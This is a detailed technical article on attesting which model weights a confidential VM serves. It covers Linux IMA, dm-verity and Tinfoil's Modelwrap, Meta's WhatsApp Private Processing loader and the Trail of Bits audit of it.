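The number 10 identifies the register. The second field is the hash of the entry's contents, and "ima-ng" is the name of the default entry format. The next two fields are the file's hash, which the verifier compares with the approved hash r, and the file's path. The entry's hash also covers the path, so editing the path later would break the replay.

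The path is still weak evidence. The IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* warns that the path may be a link to a file stored somewhere else. Imamura describes verifiers that accept or reject particular combinations of path and hash, but for weights, verifiers should base the decision on the hash.

### A rule for weight files

The default policy in the Linux kernel's *ima policy* (2008) selects programs, libraries, kernel modules, firmware, and any file that the root user opens for reading. Weights are data, so a server that runs under an ordinary account can load them without leaving an entry. If the server's account has the number 1001, the operator needs a rule such as

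`measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ uid=1001`

FILE_CHECK applies the rule when a program opens a file, and ^MAY_READ matches any request for read access, with or without write access. The rule selects every file the server reads, so the list will also contain the tokenizer, the adapters and their settings files.

According to the IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax*, a rule cannot name a path. It can select files by their owner or by the identifier of their file system, but both are stored on the disk. A host that supplies an unprotected disk could change them so that the rule no longer matches. Selecting by the server's account number is safer because software inside the VM assigns that number.

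Even a well-chosen rule leaves some files unmeasured. The default policy excludes tmpfs, an in-memory file system, so a server could download weights to tmpfs and open them there without creating a log entry. The permit_directio option exempts files that a program reads without the kernel's usual buffering. A verifier can therefore conclude little from a missing entry unless it knows the policy. The launch measurement can cover the policy, or a rule can make the kernel measure each new policy file. That rule must already be in force, because it does not apply to the policy that introduces it.

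### Two races that the kernel reports

Linux refuses to open a running program's file for writing, and refuses to run a file that is still open for writing. Ordinary data files have no such protection, so a script could open base.bin for writing while the server is reading it. IMA does not prevent this, but it records two kinds of violation.

An open-writers violation occurs when a program opens a file for reading while another program has it open for writing. This could happen, for example, if the server starts before base.bin has finished downloading. Eric Paris, a kernel developer, explained in an early change to this code that the kernel cannot validly measure such a file because its contents could be changing.

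A time-of-measure to time-of-use violation, or ToMToU, occurs in the opposite order. The server opens base.bin, the kernel hashes it, and another program then opens it for writing while the server still has it open. The hash was correct when the kernel calculated it, but it may not match the bytes the server later reads.

In both cases, the kernel records the cause in the system's audit log and adds a violation record to IMA's list. This record has zeros in place of the entry's hash, but the kernel extends the register with a value of all ones, so a verifier must make the same substitution during the replay to reach the signed value.

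The server can still open the file, and the approved hash may still be in the list. After an open-writers violation, the kernel still hashes the file, so a normal-looking entry can follow the violation. In a ToMToU violation, the normal entry comes first. A verifier that only searches for r could find it in either case and accept the server.

A violation does not prove that anyone altered the weights, because a program can cause one by opening the file for writing without writing anything. The verifier should treat the bytes the server loaded as unknown. If the file did not change, the kernel may never hash it again, and even if it does, the new log entry does not show that the server reloaded the file. The safest response to a violation on a weight file is to reject the server until its VM has restarted and loaded the model without another violation.

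### Changes in recent kernels

Older kernels could record the same problem many times. Zohar (2025), IMA's maintainer, saw no benefit in this and limited the records. The kernel now reports one open-writers violation for a file until all its writers have closed it. After a ToMToU violation, it reports no more of these for that file until another program opens the file for reading. Torvalds merged both limits into Linux 6.15 in *Commit a2d4f473*. One violation can therefore represent hundreds of attempts to open a weight file for writing, so a verifier should not judge how serious the problem was by the number of violations.

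Lawler (2026) reports in *[PATCH v6 3/3] ima* that IMA could not use its normal method to detect changes on XFS, a common Linux file system, and sometimes measured unchanged files again. Each repetition would take another 70 seconds for the example's weights. Zohar's fixes for Linux 7.1 also add a second method of detecting changes for file systems that do not support the normal one.

Linux 7.2 affects verifiers more directly because it lets old records be removed from the measurement list, which can use a lot of kernel memory (Zohar, 2026, *[GIT PULL] integrity*). Whoever removes the records has to store them safely and make them available to verifiers. If a saved record is lost or altered, a new verifier that replays the list will not get the signed value, and attestation will fail.

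### Storage that returns different bytes

IMA can record a violation only when programs inside the VM open files. A host that changes the disk from outside opens no files in the VM, so the kernel records no violation. Bohling, Mueller and colleagues built such an attack (*Subverting Linux' Integrity Measurement Architecture*, 2020). They modified the virtual disk in QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, so that it returned a file's original bytes on the first read and altered bytes on later reads.

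The attack exploits the same double read as the race in the start script. If the kernel has discarded part of the file from memory since IMA hashed it, the kernel reads that part from disk again, and IMA does not check the second copy.

Bohling and colleagues gave their virtual machine 512 MiB of memory and turned on IMA's appraisal mode, which refuses files with the wrong hash. Their test program examined a large array inside its own file and reported any altered bytes. In some tests, the program first waited two minutes while another program used up memory.

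| Size of the test program | Conditions | Share of the array altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 MiB | Checked immediately | 0% |
| 768 MiB | Checked immediately | 99.99% |
| 64 MiB | Checked after a wait, with 1 MiB used by another program | 0% |
| 64 MiB | Checked after a wait, with 256 MiB used by another program | 64% |
| 384 MiB | Checked after a wait, with 1 MiB used by another program | 99.99% |
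| 1 MiB | Run a second time, after the testers emptied the file cache | 100% |

IMA accepted the program every time. The paper gives both 20 and 50 as the number of runs averaged for the waiting programs, but the differences in the results are too large for this inconsistency to matter.

The 768 MiB program did not fit in memory, and 140 GB of weights may not either. On a VM with 64 GB of memory, the kernel would have to fetch at least 76 GB a second time. Extra memory helps but does not guarantee protection, since the disk altered almost all of the 384 MiB program even though it was smaller than the machine's memory. The last row resembles a restart of the inference server. The kernel has already measured the weights and detects no change, so it reads them from the disk again without hashing them.

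These tests used programs, not data files, but the result should also apply to weights, because IMA also hashes a data file in one pass before the server reads it.

Bohling and colleagues had to assume that someone had tampered with a disk or its firmware, perhaps during delivery, and they acknowledge that IMA was not originally designed to cover such tampering. This condition is much easier to meet with a confidential VM, because the host supplies the virtual disk and only has to choose when to switch to the altered bytes. In some tests, Linux read the target area once more than expected while mounting the disk, but a host can watch the reads and wait until IMA has finished reading the file before switching.

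### Defences against a malicious disk

The kernel can defeat this attack by checking data every time it reads it from the disk. Linux's fs-verity does this for individual read-only files. It stores a hash tree with each file and checks each part against the tree whenever the kernel reads that part from the disk, including after the kernel has discarded an earlier copy. A related feature, dm-verity, protects a whole disk.

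Bohling and colleagues considered it a drawback that neither mechanism recorded its hashes in a TPM, which left a remote verifier with less evidence. A 2022 change to the Linux kernel's *ima policy* largely fixes this for fs-verity. With the option digest_type=verity, IMA's entry contains the file's fs-verity digest, which is a hash of the tree's root and some metadata. The verifier learns which file the server opened, and fs-verity checks later reads against the same tree. The digest differs from an ordinary hash of the file, so the verifier needs a new reference value. If a file selected by the rule has no fs-verity digest, the kernel marks its entry with the same zeros it uses for a violation.

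Bohling and colleagues also suggest that IMA could record a separate hash for each block of a file. They propose blocks of perhaps 4 MiB, because a TPM is too slow for small ones. The example's weights would then need about 33,000 entries, compared with about 5,000 for everything a reasonable policy measures at boot. A single entry for a hash tree seems better for large models.

Disk encryption that detects alterations is another defence, since a host without the key cannot produce valid altered data. The host might still return an older version of a block unless the format also guards against that. A loader that hashes the same copy it uses also avoids the problem, but the verifier must then rely on the loader's hash instead of IMA's, which comes from a separate read.

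### Refusing access with appraisal

Measurement never blocks a file, so an unapproved model can start serving requests before a verifier reads the measurement list. In appraisal mode, the kernel compares the file with a hash or signature stored alongside it and can refuse to open the file if they do not match.

A stored hash gives no protection against the host, which can replace both the weights and the hash on an unprotected disk so that they match. The operator can instead use the option appraise_type=imasig to require a signature, and put the public key in the measured image. The host cannot sign altered weights without the private key.

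But whoever holds that key can approve any model, and an old model with a valid signature would still pass. A verifier who needs a particular model should therefore also ask for a measurement rule, so that the list identifies the file that passed.

On some builds, the kernel command line can also weaken appraisal by changing its mode. In "enforce" mode, the kernel blocks access to a file that fails appraisal. In "log" mode it only reports the failure, and in "fix" mode it replaces the stored hash with the file's new one. The verifier therefore has to check the mode as part of the launch evidence. Even "enforce" mode with signatures would not stop a disk that returns different data after the check, since Bohling and colleagues' attack succeeded with appraisal enforced.

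### What the list leaves out

IMA measures only regular files. It does not measure weights received over the network, which vLLM and SGLang support, unless a program saves them to a file that the policy covers and then opens that file. It also does not hash the tensors that a server builds from a file, the copy on the GPU, or any later change to either, such as a weight swap.

An entry also does not show what a program did with the file. The default format contains no process name, so a backup tool that reads the approved weights under the server's account produces the same entry as the server does when it loads them.

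When several models have entries, the list may not show which one is in use. Suppose the server loads model A, switches to model B, and then returns to A. The kernel measured A the first time and has detected no change, so the list contains A and B once each. The list would be the same if the server had stayed on B. The verifier can conclude that programs opened both files, but has to learn from the server which model is in use.

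## Fixing the weights at boot with a verified disk

A launch measurement can identify weights that the server has not read yet if it covers the hash of the weights and the code that rejects any data that doesn't match that hash. Both are small, so measuring them is quick even for a very large model.

The kernel command line is a convenient place for the hash because the launch evidence already covers it. The host supplies the command line and could change the hash, but that would change the measurement too. COCOON is a network of GPU owners who run AI models for other people inside Intel TDX virtual machines. Its *TDX and Guest Images* describes this use of the command line for the operating system's own files. A script in the initial RAM disk takes the hash from the command line and passes it to dm-verity, the Linux kernel feature that checks each block of a disk as the kernel reads it.

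An operator with more than one value to fix can list them in a configuration file and put only that file's hash on the command line. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves AI models from confidential VMs, does this for model weights. The chain in its system runs as follows:

weights → root hash → configuration file → hash of the file → kernel command line → launch measurement

Changing one byte of the weights changes every hash that depends on it. When the VM starts, it checks the configuration file against the hash on the command line, then uses the root hash in the file to check the weights. It has to use the same copy of the file for both steps, or an attacker could replace the file after it has been checked and before the root hash is read.

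### A hash tree for 140 GB

An ordinary hash of a 140 GB file is of no use until someone has read the whole file. A hash tree makes it possible to check any small part separately. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* gives an example with blocks of 4,096 bytes and the hash function SHA-256. Each hash is 32 bytes long, so one block has room for 128 of them. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the tree has four levels of hashes above the data:

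| Level | Contents | Blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | The weights | 34,179,688 |
| 1 | Hashes of the data blocks | 267,029 |
| 2 | Hashes of the level 1 blocks | 2,087 |
| 3 | Hashes of the level 2 blocks | 17 |
| 4 | Hashes of the level 3 blocks | 1 |

The root hash is the hash of the single block at level 4. Every hash also includes a salt, a fixed value that the packaging tool adds to each block. The four levels take about 1.1 GB, or 0.79% of the size of the weights. They can be on the same untrusted disk as the weights, because only the 32-byte root hash has to come from a trusted source.

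The tree of signed records described earlier combines hashes in pairs. For 34 million blocks, a tree of pairs would need 26 levels.

### A read, step by step

Suppose the inference server needs a part of the model in data block 1,000,000, counting blocks and entries from zero.

1. The kernel looks for the block in memory. If it has a copy from an earlier read, it has already checked that copy and returns it.
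2. Otherwise, it requests the block from the host and copies the answer into the VM's encrypted memory.
3. It hashes the block and compares the result with entry 64 in block 7,812 of level 1.
4. If it has not checked that level 1 block before, it hashes it and compares the result with entry 4 in block 61 of level 2. It continues in the same way through levels 3 and 4.
5. It compares the hash of the level 4 block with the root hash.
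6. If everything matches, the server receives the data. If anything differs, the read fails with an error.

The server needs no changes because it makes ordinary read requests and the kernel verifies the data. The first read may require four hash blocks, but later reads usually require fewer. Each level 1 hash block covers 512 KiB of data, so a server that reads the model in order needs a new one only once every 128 data blocks.

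This defeats the malicious disk that Bohling and colleagues built, because the kernel rechecks a block whenever it fetches that block again. The host can still damage the disk and prevent the model from loading, but it cannot use the disk to make the server load different weights.

Two dm-verity options undo this protection. With "ignore_corruption", the kernel logs a bad block and returns it anyway. With "check_at_most_once", it checks each data block only on the first read, to save time. According to the kernel documentation, this detects only changes made while the system is off, so a host that changes a block after its first read could again go undetected. The verifier therefore needs the options as well as the root hash.

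### Packaging a model with Modelwrap

Tinfoil's open-source tool Modelwrap turns a model into a disk image with a reproducible root hash. Tinfoil's *Model weights* uses Google's Gemma 4 31B as an example. Packaging and starting the model involves these steps:

1. The operator chooses a repository on Hugging Face and one exact version of it, called a commit. Modelwrap downloads the files, checks them against Hugging Face's checksums and arranges them in a standard folder structure.
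2. It packs the files into EROFS, a read-only file system.
3. It builds the hash tree, adds it to the image and outputs the root hash.
4. The operator copies the commit and the root hash into the configuration file, which has to be in a public GitHub repository.
5. An automated workflow on GitHub calculates the measurements that a VM with this configuration should have. It signs them and adds them to the transparency log of Sigstore, a public, append-only record of signatures.
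6. The VM starts, checks the configuration file, sets up dm-verity with the root hash and mounts the image read-only. The inference server then loads the model from a folder whose name contains the root hash.

Anyone who repeats steps 1 to 3 should get the same root hash. A different version of the packing software might arrange the same files differently and produce a different hash, so Modelwrap runs a fixed set of tools inside a container with a known hash. Tinfoil also numbers each version of the image layout, and the configuration file can record which version the operator used.

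The settings for dm-verity need protection too. The hash tree normally follows a header that contains the salt, block sizes and amount of data. The kernel ignores this header, but the program that sets up dm-verity may read it, and the host can alter it. In the July 2026 release of Tinfoil's *modelwrap*, the VM takes nothing from the header. It derives the salt from the model's name and commit, and the code fixes the hash function and block sizes. The configuration file contains the amount of data (62,578,683,904 bytes for Gemma 4 31B).

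A company can also package private weights from a local folder. Its users can't rebuild the image, but they can tell from an unchanged root hash that the disk still contains the same model.

### What the client compares

Before a client sends a prompt, Tinfoil's software library checks the attestation report and the server's key as described in the first section. The reference values come from the public log, according to Tinfoil's documentation. The library fetches the release's signed measurements, checks their signature and their origin in the log, and compares them with the measurements in the report.

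A match shows that the VM runs a configuration the operator published. To learn which model that configuration specifies, someone has to open the file and find the commit and root hash, and ideally they would also rebuild the image. One person can do this for every user because the file and the log are public.

The log makes a change of model visible but does not prevent it. On Tinfoil's shared service, clients verify a router in its own confidential VM, and the router verifies the VMs that run the models. The router's code assigns a GitHub repository to each model name, so pointing a name to another repository would change the router's measurement. But the router looks up the latest release in that repository while it runs. If Tinfoil published a release with different weights there, the router would accept it without any change to the router's own measurement.

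An inspector who has approved a particular model therefore has to follow the releases. Tinfoil serves a page from inside the router's VM that lists the release and expected measurement for each model. Each answer also includes the name of the machine that produced it. A client could compare the listed release with the one it approved, but it would still depend on the router's code to report the release correctly.

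### Storage and loading time

Tinfoil tested Modelwrap on three models. These are the developer's own measurements, from a post that it last updated in June 2026.

| Model | Size | Time to build the image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

The hash tree added about 0.8% to the size of each image, which agrees with the calculation for the 140 GB example. The operator builds each image only once, and at the speed of the two larger models, the example's image would take a little over three minutes to build.

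Verification slows loading much more. Tinfoil found that reading all the model files from fast solid-state disks took about 80% longer with dm-verity when none of the data was already in memory. If that proportion held at 2 GB per second, the example's loading time would rise from 70 seconds to 126. The difference would probably be smaller on a slower disk, since the processor could do more of the hashing while it waited for data.

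A newer kernel should reduce the delay. Biggers (2025), in *[PATCH 4/4] dm-verity*, proposed hashing data blocks two at a time, which some processors can do almost twice as fast. Overall read speed rose by roughly 35% in his tests, although he cautions that the figure "jumps around a lot". Tinfoil expects a similar gain from Linux 6.19. The example would then load in about 93 seconds, a third longer than without verification, if results from different machines can be combined this way.

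After the server has copied the weights to the GPU, dm-verity has nothing left to do and adds no time to users' requests.

### Other ways to protect the files

The main alternatives differ in what happens if the host changes the disk after the first check.

| Method | When the VM checks the weights | If the host changes the disk later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights in the initial RAM disk | Once, at boot | No effect, because the VM uses the copy in its memory |
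| dm-verity | At every read from the disk | The read fails |
| Signature checked after download | Once | The server may load altered weights |
| fs-verity | At every read from the disk | The read fails, but the host may swap whole files |
| Encryption without authentication | Never | Altered blocks turn into random data |
| Authenticated encryption | At every read from the disk | The read fails, unless the host restores old data |

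One way to put the weights inside the VM image is to include them in the initial RAM disk, where they are as safe from the host as the model in Li and colleagues' fixed images. Microsoft discusses this option for the programs that confidential containers need, and notes that an initial RAM disk alone is impractical for many workloads because its contents are static. Storing a large model this way is even less practical because of its size.

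The image's main disk has room for the weights, but the boot process does not normally hash that disk in full. The weights are safe there only if the kernel checks each read, for example with dm-verity. This gives the same protection as Modelwrap but uses one root hash instead of two. Tinfoil prefers separate disks because most of the software is the same for every model, so it can maintain one VM image and attach whichever model disk the configuration specifies.

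#### Signed models

A signature gives evidence of who published the model, which a root hash does not. OpenSSF, an open-source software security foundation, has published a standard format for signing models, and NVIDIA uses it for the models in its NGC catalogue. The signature covers a list of hashes, one for each file, including the settings and the tokenizer. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) also recommends signed claims about models, and explains that users must first decide whether they trust the signer.

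If a server checks this signature after a download and then reads the files again to load them, it is open to the same race as the start script. Tinfoil gives this as its reason for using dm-verity. But signatures and dm-verity work well together. Whoever packages the model can check the publisher's signature before building the image, and dm-verity then protects the image until the server loads it.

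#### Files protected one at a time

With fs-verity, each file has its own hash tree. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* recommends it for files on a writable disk that need separate updates, and dm-verity for read-only file systems. A large file's tree is about 1/127 the size of the file, the same proportion as before. The kernel can report a file's digest immediately, whatever the file's size, because it only has to look up the root of the tree.

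But fs-verity protects a file's contents, not its name. Programs can still rename or delete a protected file, and the host can change the folders on a disk it supplies. The host could swap two models that both have valid hash trees, or replace one with an ordinary file that has none. The loader therefore has to open the file, confirm that fs-verity is active, compare the digest with an approved value, and load the weights from that same open file. If it closed the file and opened the path again, it might get a different model. Since dm-verity works below the file system, its root hash also covers names and folders.

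#### Encrypted disks

Encryption hides the weights from the host but does not always reveal changes. The encrypted version of Modelwrap uses AES-XTS, a common disk encryption method. If the host alters an encrypted block, the VM decrypts it to random data without detecting the change. Modelwrap therefore encrypts the complete dm-verity image, including the hash tree. The VM decrypts each block and then checks it against the hash tree, so an altered block fails the check.

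Authenticated encryption detects altered blocks, but the host may still be able to return old ones. Tinfoil's documentation warns that its encrypted storage volumes do not prevent the host from returning old blocks or an older copy of the whole disk. COCOON acknowledges the same limitation. If an operator stores version 1 of a model on such a volume and later overwrites it with version 2, using the same key, the host could restore the old copy and the VM would load version 1. A measured root hash prevents this because it matches only one version.

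Anyone with the key can also write a new model that passes the check. Authenticated encryption therefore shows that the data came from someone with the key, which doesn't help a user worried about the operator.

### Does the approved model have to be running?

The verified disk establishes that any data the kernel returns from it belongs to the approved image. This alone cannot prove what the title of Tinfoil's post claims, *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*. To identify the model that answers at t5, a verifier also has to know that all the weights came from this disk and that nothing changed them afterwards.

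The server might never use the verified disk. A configuration file can list an approved model while the server's start command points to a different folder. The model name that users see doesn't show which model is running, because the operator sets it separately and can choose any name. Tinfoil allows operators to keep the container image with the inference server private, and the configuration identifies the image only by its hash. A private image could contain a second, smaller model and use it for every request, and the client's checks would all still succeed. Someone the verifier trusts has to inspect the image to confirm that the server uses the approved model.

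The settings also affect how the server runs the correct files. Tinfoil's post begins with the worry that a provider might quietly reduce a model's precision or shorten its context window. Both can happen after the server has read the original weights, so the root hash would stay the same. A verifier can look for such options in the start command, which is part of the measured configuration.

#### Routes around the disk

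A server that accepts weights over the network, from a writable folder or from another process can replace the approved model without changing the verified disk. vLLM's and SGLang's update endpoints and SGLang's weight cache are examples. The kernel would report no error, because the server never read a bad block from that disk.

Tinfoil's sample configuration for vLLM closes the most obvious of these routes. A proxy inside the VM forwards requests for only three addresses: chat completions, the list of models and a health check. According to Tinfoil's *Networking & routing*, the proxy rejects all others with a "not found" error, so an operator outside the VM can't reach the calls that update weights or load adapters. The container also has no internet access by default, so the server can't download another model. The launch measurement covers these rules through the configuration file.

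The same sample gives the server two writable folders in memory, of 512 MB and 2 GB. Neither could hold the 62.6 GB model, but either could hold the rank-32 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B mentioned earlier, which takes up about 162 MB at two bytes per parameter. With the network rules in place, an attacker would need to exploit a flaw in the server to put an adapter there and load it.

Other configurations are less strict. Tinfoil's *Configuration reference* lists several settings that a verifier should look for:

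- An environment variable can appear in the file with its value or as a name alone. If only the name is there, the operator sets the value separately and the measurement does not cover it. A bare entry for VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING would let the operator decide later whether the server accepts new adapters.
- Persistent volumes are writable, and their contents are not measured. A server that loads weights or adapters from one has no protection from dm-verity.
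- The setting "cvm_admin" gives a container control of the entire VM. Together with remote login, it would let an administrator start another server or change the weights in memory.

A careful reader can find all of these settings in the public file, but a program that only compares measurements will miss them.

COCOON leaves more outside the measurement. Its model images also have dm-verity hashes, but COCOON lists the model's name and download location among the settings it does not measure, and says these cannot affect correctness. That is true only if measured code or the client compares the model's hash with an approved value. According to COCOON's guide for GPU owners, a contract on the TON blockchain holds the list of supported model hashes. The contract's address is also unmeasured. If a worker relied on that address alone, its owner could point it to another contract with a different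 list, so the client has to know the right address independently.

#### Conditions for the attested image

A verified disk identifies the served model if the attested image meets all of these conditions:

1. The root hash and the dm-verity options come from measured values, and a failed check stops the read.
2. The server loads its weights, tokenizer and settings from the verified disk, and no adapter from anywhere else.
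3. It has no usable way to receive other weights while it runs, whether through an endpoint, a plugin, a cache or a writable folder.
4. No other process in the VM can answer users' requests or write to the GPU memory that holds the weights.
5. Nobody can log in with administrator rights or load new code into the kernel.
6. The verifier, or someone it trusts, can inspect the software that the measurements identify.

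NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* recommends an image that would meet several of these. The image contains the inference server and the few programs needed to start, attest and monitor it, and it has no remote or interactive login. Any emergency access needs separate approval.

Even then, a flaw in the server could let an attacker change the weights in GPU memory. On machines with several H100 or H200 GPUs, Tinfoil requires operators to explicitly accept unencrypted links between the GPUs. Data on those links has already passed the disk check, so dm-verity would not detect a change there. An attacker would probably need physical access to make one.

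### A new measurement for every model

Because the root hash is fixed at boot, the operator can't change the model without starting a new VM. To update a model on Tinfoil, the operator prepares the new commit, replaces two values in the configuration file, publishes a release and deploys it. Modelwrap downloads only the changed files, which saves time on small updates, but the server still has to load all the weights again.

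Verifiers then need a new reference value. Tinfoil's clients can get it from the public log, but a verifier who approves each model separately has to review the change first. In NVIDIA's design, the operator's key server does not release decryption keys for production until someone has recorded and approved the new measurements.

Changes to the software also produce new measurements. Each configuration file specifies a version of the VM image, so an operator with 20 models who updates that image every month creates 240 new measurements a year. If each model also changes four times a year, that adds another 80. On AMD hardware, one launch measurement covers both the software and the model, so a verifier cannot tell from a new value whether the operator changed the model or fixed a kernel bug. The root hash in the configuration file is better for tracking the model because it changes only when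 the packaged files or their layout change.

The kernel can also require a valid signature on the root hash before it sets up a disk. An operator could then measure only the public key and sign the root hash of each new model. This avoids a new measurement for every update, but the measurement would identify who can approve models rather than which model the server loads.

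## Admitting new models after boot through a measured loader

If the kernel accepts any root hash with a valid signature, the operator can change models without changing the launch measurement. A measured loader applies the same idea to every file a server needs after boot. It is a program inside the confidential VM that admits only files that satisfy a fixed rule. The launch measurement covers both the program and the rule, so a verifier who approves the rule doesn't have to approve each file.

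A measured loader reduces the number of reference values. The operator with 20 models in the previous section produced 320 new measurements a year. If all 20 models ran on one image with a measured loader, the monthly software updates would produce 12 new measurements a year and the model updates would produce none.

### From the host's disk to the attestation report

A measured loader handles a new model in five steps:

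1. It fetches the file by copying it from the host or the network into the VM's encrypted memory.
2. It hashes that copy.
3. It checks the hash against the rule.
4. If the hash passes, it loads the model from the same copy.
5. It adds the hash, and any proof that the rule requires, to the evidence sent with later attestation reports.

Copying the file before hashing it avoids the race between hashing and loading. The loader must also keep the server from starting if the check fails. The last step lets a verifier identify which acceptable model is running, rather than know only that the model is acceptable.

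The simplest rule is to accept only files whose hashes appear in a manifest inside the measured image. The operator can't add a model to the manifest without changing the launch measurement. A more flexible rule is to accept any file whose hash has a valid proof from a transparency log, like the one Tinfoil's clients consult.

In the notation of the first section, a verified disk establishes that H(w_check) = r. A loader with a transparency log establishes only

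H(w_check) ∈ L(t)

where L(t) is the set of hashes that the log contains and the rule still accepts at time t. The operator can add to this set after the verifier has approved the image, though each addition is public.

### Meta's package loader

WhatsApp's Private Processing uses AI models to summarise messages and suggest replies. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its parent company, Meta, can't read them, and Private Processing is supposed to keep them secret from Meta while the models run on Meta's servers. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the design. Users' phones connect to a confidential VM called the orchestrator, which passes requests to other confidential VMs, the predictors. These run the language models on NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

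Each VM's launch measurement covers the initial RAM disk, which checks the root file system against a hash. The root file system contains the package loader and an attestation agent, which assembles the evidence for clients. Before the VM starts, the host puts the application, its manifest and a proof from the log in a shared folder. The package loader copies the application into the VM, measures it, checks it against the manifest and the proof, and only then starts it.

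Meta describes a manifest in the root file system and another that arrives with each package. Only the first is part of the measured image. Since Meta lets different versions of an application run on the same image, the image probably can't contain the hashes of all of them. For versions whose hashes it lacks, the loader has to use the proof from the log to decide what to accept.

The VM loads its application once, at boot, and can't switch versions without a reset. According to Meta, this "avoids time-of-check-to-time-of-use concerns" in the measurement of the application. That is true for the program, but the weights can change in memory while the program stays the same. The predictors use vLLM, which has functions for replacing weights. Meta has removed the VM's network interfaces and lets traffic in only through a few controlled channels, so a verifier would have to check that none of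 these channels can be used to call those functions.

To update the software, Meta starts new VMs, sends new traffic to them and shuts down the old ones. The measured loader therefore saves the verifier from approving a new launch measurement, but it doesn't save model loading time.

### Separate namespaces for models and prompts

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the log. When Meta releases a file, it submits the file's hash, and Cloudflare returns a signature with a timestamp and a sequence number. This signature is the proof the package loader checks.

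Meta divides the log into 12 namespaces, each for one kind of file, such as language models, system prompts, VM images or applications. Another namespace covers a cache that the model server uses while running, which is useful because vLLM itself doesn't check its cache. System prompts need proofs too, since a new one can change a model's answers without changing its weights.

A proof is valid only in its own namespace, so the host can't pass off a file logged for one purpose as something else. Separate namespaces also let Meta set a different expiry period for each kind of file. Models expire after a few months because Meta updates them irregularly, while base VM images expire within weeks because Meta releases new ones weekly.

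Expiry dates are useful only if the VM's clock is right, and a malicious host could turn it back. Meta's VMs therefore get an authenticated timestamp over the network at boot and then count forward with an AMD processor timer that the host can't influence. The client also sends its own time with each request, and the server uses the later of the two.

If Meta releases a faulty file by accident, it can add the file to a revocation list. It publishes a new list every three hours, and each list's signature is valid for 24 hours. Suppose Cloudflare signs a list at 9:00 on Monday and Meta revokes a model an hour later. The noon list will include the model, but a host that keeps supplying the old list could get clients to accept the model until 9:00 on Tuesday. A shorter validity period would reduce this delay, but a brief failure to deliver the lists could then stop the whole service.

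Meta also reboots all the VMs regularly, though it doesn't specify how often. A reboot clears the VM's memory and makes the loader check every file again.

### Proofs in every connection

For each new connection, the attestation agent creates a key pair and bundles the client's nonce, AMD's certificates and the proofs for everything the VM has loaded. It then requests an attestation report whose report data contains hashes of the public key and of the bundle. The client can follow the chain from AMD's signature to the bundle, and from there to the logged hash of each file.

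Meta argues that creating new evidence for each session lets clients maintain their trust in the VM. But a new signature doesn't update the model's hash, just as it doesn't update the launch measurement. Meta doesn't describe rehashing the weights for each connection, so the evidence would not reflect a change to them after loading.

The user's phone directly verifies the orchestrator but not the predictors, which the orchestrator verifies under its own measured policy. The user therefore relies on the orchestrator's code to reject a predictor with an unlogged model. WhatsApp users can afterwards export reports with attestation details for every VM that processed the request, but these reports are off by default.

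### What a client learns about a private model

Meta makes its programs available to eligible researchers but keeps its models and system prompts private. For a private model, the log shows that Meta registered a file with a particular hash at a particular time, but not what the model does.

Researchers can still use the hash to check whether the loader admitted the same model in March and April, or whether two of them sent requests to the same model. But if the hash changes, they can't tell whether Meta made a small correction or installed a completely different model. Imamura's proposal to link a model's hash to attested test results would help them judge how much the model had changed.

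Several models can also be valid at once. If models expired after three months and Meta released one a month, about three would have valid proofs at any time, and the rule would accept any of them. A verifier who has approved one particular model therefore also has to compare that model's hash with the one in the evidence.

An operator might try to give one user a different model from everyone else. Meta makes this harder by hiding users' identities while it assigns them to VMs. Requests first pass through another company's relay, which removes the user's network address.

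### The Trail of Bits audit

Before the service launched, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses. In February 2025, six consultants spent a combined 12 weeks examining the design, infrastructure and code. They assumed that attackers could include Meta engineers with access to the machines. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues, including eight high-severity ones. Meta resolved 16 and partially resolved four. The other eight were of low or informational severity.

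Trail of Bits' shorter account, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (April 2026), highlights several of the high-severity issues, including these three.

#### Environment variables read after measurement

The VM read some settings from a host-supplied disk image that the launch measurement did not cover. One file in the image set environment variables for a program that ran at startup. Certain variables can make a program load additional code, so a malicious insider could have used the file to run their own code in the VM with full administrator rights while the attestation report still looked normal.

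Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables, whose values can have at most 50 characters and contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. Limiting the names matters at least as much as limiting the characters, because if a server accepted the variable VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING, the operator could set it to "True", which passes the character check, and then load adapters after attestation.

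#### Unmeasured hardware tables

When a VM boots, the host gives it tables that describe its virtual hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the kernel runs as it sets up the devices. The launch measurement didn't cover the tables, so a malicious host could have used them to read or change the VM's memory. Hess and colleagues demonstrated this by writing a chosen value to memory from a fake device.

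Meta replaced the boot software with a version that checks the tables against an expected hash. The launch measurement covers this hash, so the host can't change it unnoticed.

#### Reports that an attacker could replay

Meta's attestation reports did not contain a nonce, a random value supplied by the client. An attacker who broke into a VM once and stole its key could have kept using the key with the old report, even on a machine without hardware protection. Every client that connected to that machine would have taken it for a genuine VM. Meta now includes the client's nonce in each report, and clients reject a report with the wrong value.

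#### How configuration can undo a measured loader

The first two flaws would have defeated the package loader even if it had worked perfectly. Suppose the loader hashes an approved model, finds a valid proof and passes the model to the server. Code that an attacker injected through an environment variable could then replace the weights in memory. The evidence would still contain the approved hash, and every client would accept it.

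Trail of Bits recommends that developers either measure each piece of data or treat it as hostile. Each of Meta's two fixes uses one of these approaches. Meta measures the expected hash of the hardware tables, so the tables can't vary without a new launch measurement. It validates the environment variables, which lets their values vary between machines but requires the developer to anticipate every harmful value. I would measure any setting that affects which weights the server loads, and reserve validation for details such as network addresses.

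### Flaws in the loader and the log

Some of the audit's findings concerned the loading process itself.

| Problem | Possible result | Status in August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The main service started even if a private file failed its check | The VM could run with an altered model | Resolved |
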